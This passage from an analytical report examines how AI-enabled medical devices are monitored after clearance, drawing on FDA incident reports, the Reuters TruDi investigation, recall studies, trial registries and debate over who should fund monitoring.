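A device with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that these two manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. Many of the Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. MAUDE held only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff follow patients' heart rates remotely, but in both cases the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Nobody can calculate rates from these counts without knowing how often people use each product.

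The reports' event labels are unreliable too. About 91% of the reports are classed as malfunctions, and only two as deaths. Both people who died used the Dario meter, but according to the reports, neither death was related to it.

All 943 reports lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without locations, a reviewer who finds 30 similar complaints about an AI device cannot tell whether they came from 30 hospitals, which would suggest a fault in the software, or from one hospital with a new scanner.

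People also do not report problems they do not think of as incidents. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of triage software that emergency doctors find useless and learn to ignore. No patient is hurt and nothing has broken, so nobody files a report and the FDA never learns that the product does not work.

### The TruDi navigation system

Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, shows how heavily people can rely on incident reports. It concerns TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, when the system had been on the market for about three years.

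Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

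Both lawsuits allege that the AI contributed to the injuries, and one alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to the device. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records confidential.

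The timing is suggestive, but the counts don't show whether the rate per operation rose. The annual number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three (eight in three years) to about 25 (100 in about four years). If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate would not have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and publicity or litigation may prompt people to report older incidents.

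The complaints do not establish the cause either. The machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instrument, which a navigation system presumably had to track before it had any AI. To establish the cause, investigators would need the software version, the site of the injury and the log of what the screen displayed. Ideally, they would also run the old software on the same data. The reports are a good reason to carry out that investigation.

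Reuters also found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about products on its list of AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of these mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern other faults, such as a cracked casing, or algorithm problems that the reporter did not mention.

According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors, discussed earlier, failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Few reports would be expected even if the AI filter made many mistakes, because clinicians never see the alerts it hides.

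### Recalls

A recall is firmer evidence than a report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. In the US, recalls include corrections such as software updates as well as removals from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against FDA recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. They had 182 recalls in total, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

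Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This figure would be exaggerated because many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had an early recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that stayed free of recalls, allowing for different lengths of follow-up. By that measure, 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk still appears to be highest at the start, which supports close monitoring in a device's first months.

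Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the clinical specialty. They suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

A later study weakens that link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled.

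| Devices | Number | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No such study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The raw figures agree with Lee's, since recalls were three times as common without a study as with one. But hardware made an even larger difference. After adjusting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year risk of recall for a typical device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both numbers. For devices with missing information, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio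 was above 1.

Part of the drop may come from the method, because the model shrinks weak associations towards zero and adjusts for problems that users had already reported. Poor validation may lead to recalls through those same problems. The safest reading is that devices without a clinical study have more recalls, but that some of the difference arises because they are more often machines with parts that can fail.

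A low recall rate does not prove safety either. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by 18 European countries, and for 22 of the 43 recalled devices they found nothing in either source. Some reports may have been filed under a different product name, but a regulator relying on reports would apparently have had no warning of problems with half of these devices. Companies also differ in how hard they look for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Larger sales would also expose more faults, and a company with better quality control may recall products that a rival would leave in use.

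Many problems arise from how people use a device, and reviewers who look only for a faulty algorithm would miss them. Ren and colleagues found recorded usage problems for 31 devices, 12 of which had been recalled. Babic and colleagues cite a study by Correia and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about harm in MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021.

### What can follow a finding

Once a hospital or manufacturer has confirmed a problem, the right response depends on its cause.

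| Step | When it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A clinician still reads the output and can allow for the error | An autonomous device has no reader to warn |
| Change the threshold | The device still ranks patients correctly but flags too few or too many | Catching more disease brings more false alarms |
| Return to an earlier version | The decline began with a software update | It does nothing if the scanner or the patients changed |
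| Suspend use, for everyone or for one group | The cause is unknown, or the possible harm is severe | Patients return to a service that may already have a queue |
| Re-examine patients already cleared | Doctors can still treat what the device missed | Someone has to identify and recheck the right patients |

Ren and colleagues found 179 separate European field safety notices for about 40 of the 903 devices they studied. The notices describe problems ranging from labelling errors to malfunctioning algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

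Suspending a device takes authority as well as evidence. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who leads ECRI, a US nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices. He urged hospitals to decide who can authorize taking a tool out of use before they introduce it. The article distinguishes between overriding a device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. If nobody has been given the authority to suspend a device, staff may keep using it while they look for someone who can.

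Re-examination is the only step that helps patients whose disease the device has already missed. Suppose the hospital in the running example discovers the fall in sensitivity after six months. By then the device has cleared about 4,465 people, 10 of whom have the disease. If radiologists re-read every scan and recognised every case, they would read 447 scans for each case they found.

Good logs can considerably reduce the number of scans to re-read. If the hospital traced the whole decline to one scanner that produced a fifth of the scans, radiologists could re-read just those 893 and find 6 of the 10 missed cases, or one in every 149 scans. The device would have missed the other four even without the decline. A hospital that had not recorded which scanner produced each image would have to choose between re-reading every scan and not following up with the patients.

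The hospital also needs a start date. If it keeps a CUSUM chart, it can estimate when the decline began as statisticians usually do, by taking the last time the score was zero before the alarm. This estimate is rough, so a cautious hospital would start somewhat earlier.

If the hospital re-reads stored images first, it has to contact only the people whose scans look suspicious, which spares hundreds of healthy people a frightening letter. It can do the same with stored heart recordings. But if a device gave the wrong doses, the hospital would have to call patients in and examine them for damage.

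### Trials and surveillance plans on paper

Incident reports and recalls record failures. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) instead searched public documents for evidence that devices work and are being monitored. Their paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results on the trial register, and 12 had a publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind.

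The figure of three includes only trials whose primary outcome was patient-centred, and diagnostic accuracy did not qualify. This strict definition is reasonable because a device can be accurate without helping anyone, but it excludes trials that recorded deaths or complications as secondary outcomes.

The search method probably matters more. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. A trial that university researchers started after clearance would rarely appear there, so the count could easily miss independent work like the MASAI trial. The method may also help explain why industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, since companies supply the information in those summaries. Abulibdeh and colleagues also call all 34 trials prospective, although their own table lists four as retrospective.

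The count is therefore better evidence of what regulators and buyers could see at clearance than of what manufacturers learned afterwards. Even if the true number of devices with patient-centred trials were ten times the count, it would be 30, or 2% of the total.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023 and found details of a study for 368 of them. Only six of those studies were randomised trials. Demographic characteristics appeared for 31 devices. For the rest, a hospital could not tell from this information whether the people tested resembled its own patients.

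Writers on monitoring also often repeat that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a narrative review, credits this figure to Dolin and colleagues, but they took it from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*.

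The title of that review suggests that it studied what public documents disclose. If so, the 9% is the share of devices whose public documents mention surveillance, and the share with a surveillance plan could be much higher, because some manufacturers may keep their plans in confidential files. The remaining 91% almost certainly get some surveillance, since every manufacturer has to handle complaints and report serious incidents. A written plan may also commit a manufacturer to nothing more than that. The figure is fair evidence of poor transparency, but not of how many devices are monitored.

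### Who should monitor, and who should pay

Manufacturers' groups want the FDA to rely on the quality-system rules that already apply to all devices. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes their replies to the FDA's 2025 request for comments. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said manufacturers must already monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers also already collect and assess device logs.

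Manufacturers are well placed to do much of this work, but a complaints system captures only the problems people report, and a log records the device's decision but not whether the patient turned out to be ill. The existing rules would be enough only if manufacturers also obtained later diagnoses from hospitals. The Health Innovation Alliance, which also favours the existing framework, seems to accept part of this point, since it would match controls to risk and require post-market studies for high-risk devices.

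The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to update incident reporting instead, because the existing categories of malfunction, injury and death don't cover risks specific to AI, such as bias or drift. Better categories would make filed reports easier to sort, but they would not reveal missed diagnoses that nobody reports. Babic and colleagues propose a larger change. Manufacturers would send the FDA an update each quarter if they had significantly changed the training data or learned of changes in the conditions of use. They would also check whether similar patients receive similar results. This would provide information about groups of patients, much as the EU's periodic safety reports are meant to do, although manufacturers would still decide which changes counted as significant.

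Hospitals can see changes that manufacturers cannot, such as a new scanner or a clinic that has started to use the software on children. It is harder to know how well hospitals test AI for accuracy or bias, because surveys record only what people say they do. Schabacker's example of reviewing X-rays shows the difficulty. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at every image could truthfully report human review, even if each look lasts two seconds and nobody has measured how many errors the clinicians catch.

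A shared body that does not sell the device could combine hospitals' data. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure performance over time. It has also extended its problem-reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports. Regular measurement would complement these reports because it could detect a slow decline that no individual would report. The announcement gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, and Schabacker is the only source for the contract's details. Hospitals that volunteer may have better data and more staff than most, so a framework that works for them may not suit a small rural hospital.

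The FDA's capacity to do more of the work itself has shrunk. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for imaging and software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department told Reuters that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting. The agency is also still consulting on generative devices, with comments on its discussion paper due by 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

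The replies that RAPS describes do not settle how monitoring should be paid for. In the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling of missed disease by random audit takes about 7,200 checks of cleared patients, or 600 hours of a specialist's time at five minutes each. One hospital would find this hard to justify for one device, especially as every other hospital with the same software would benefit without paying. If fifty hospitals shared the work, each would need to check 144 patients, which takes 12 hours.

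The strongest case is for manufacturers to fund the shared audit in proportion to their sales and for an independent body to run it. Manufacturers would pass some of the cost on in their prices, but every buyer would then contribute and no hospital could leave the checking to others. The pooled result would describe the average hospital and could hide a failure at one of the 50, so each hospital would still have to pay for its own cheaper checks, such as counting the patients the device flags each month and testing it after every scanner upgrade.
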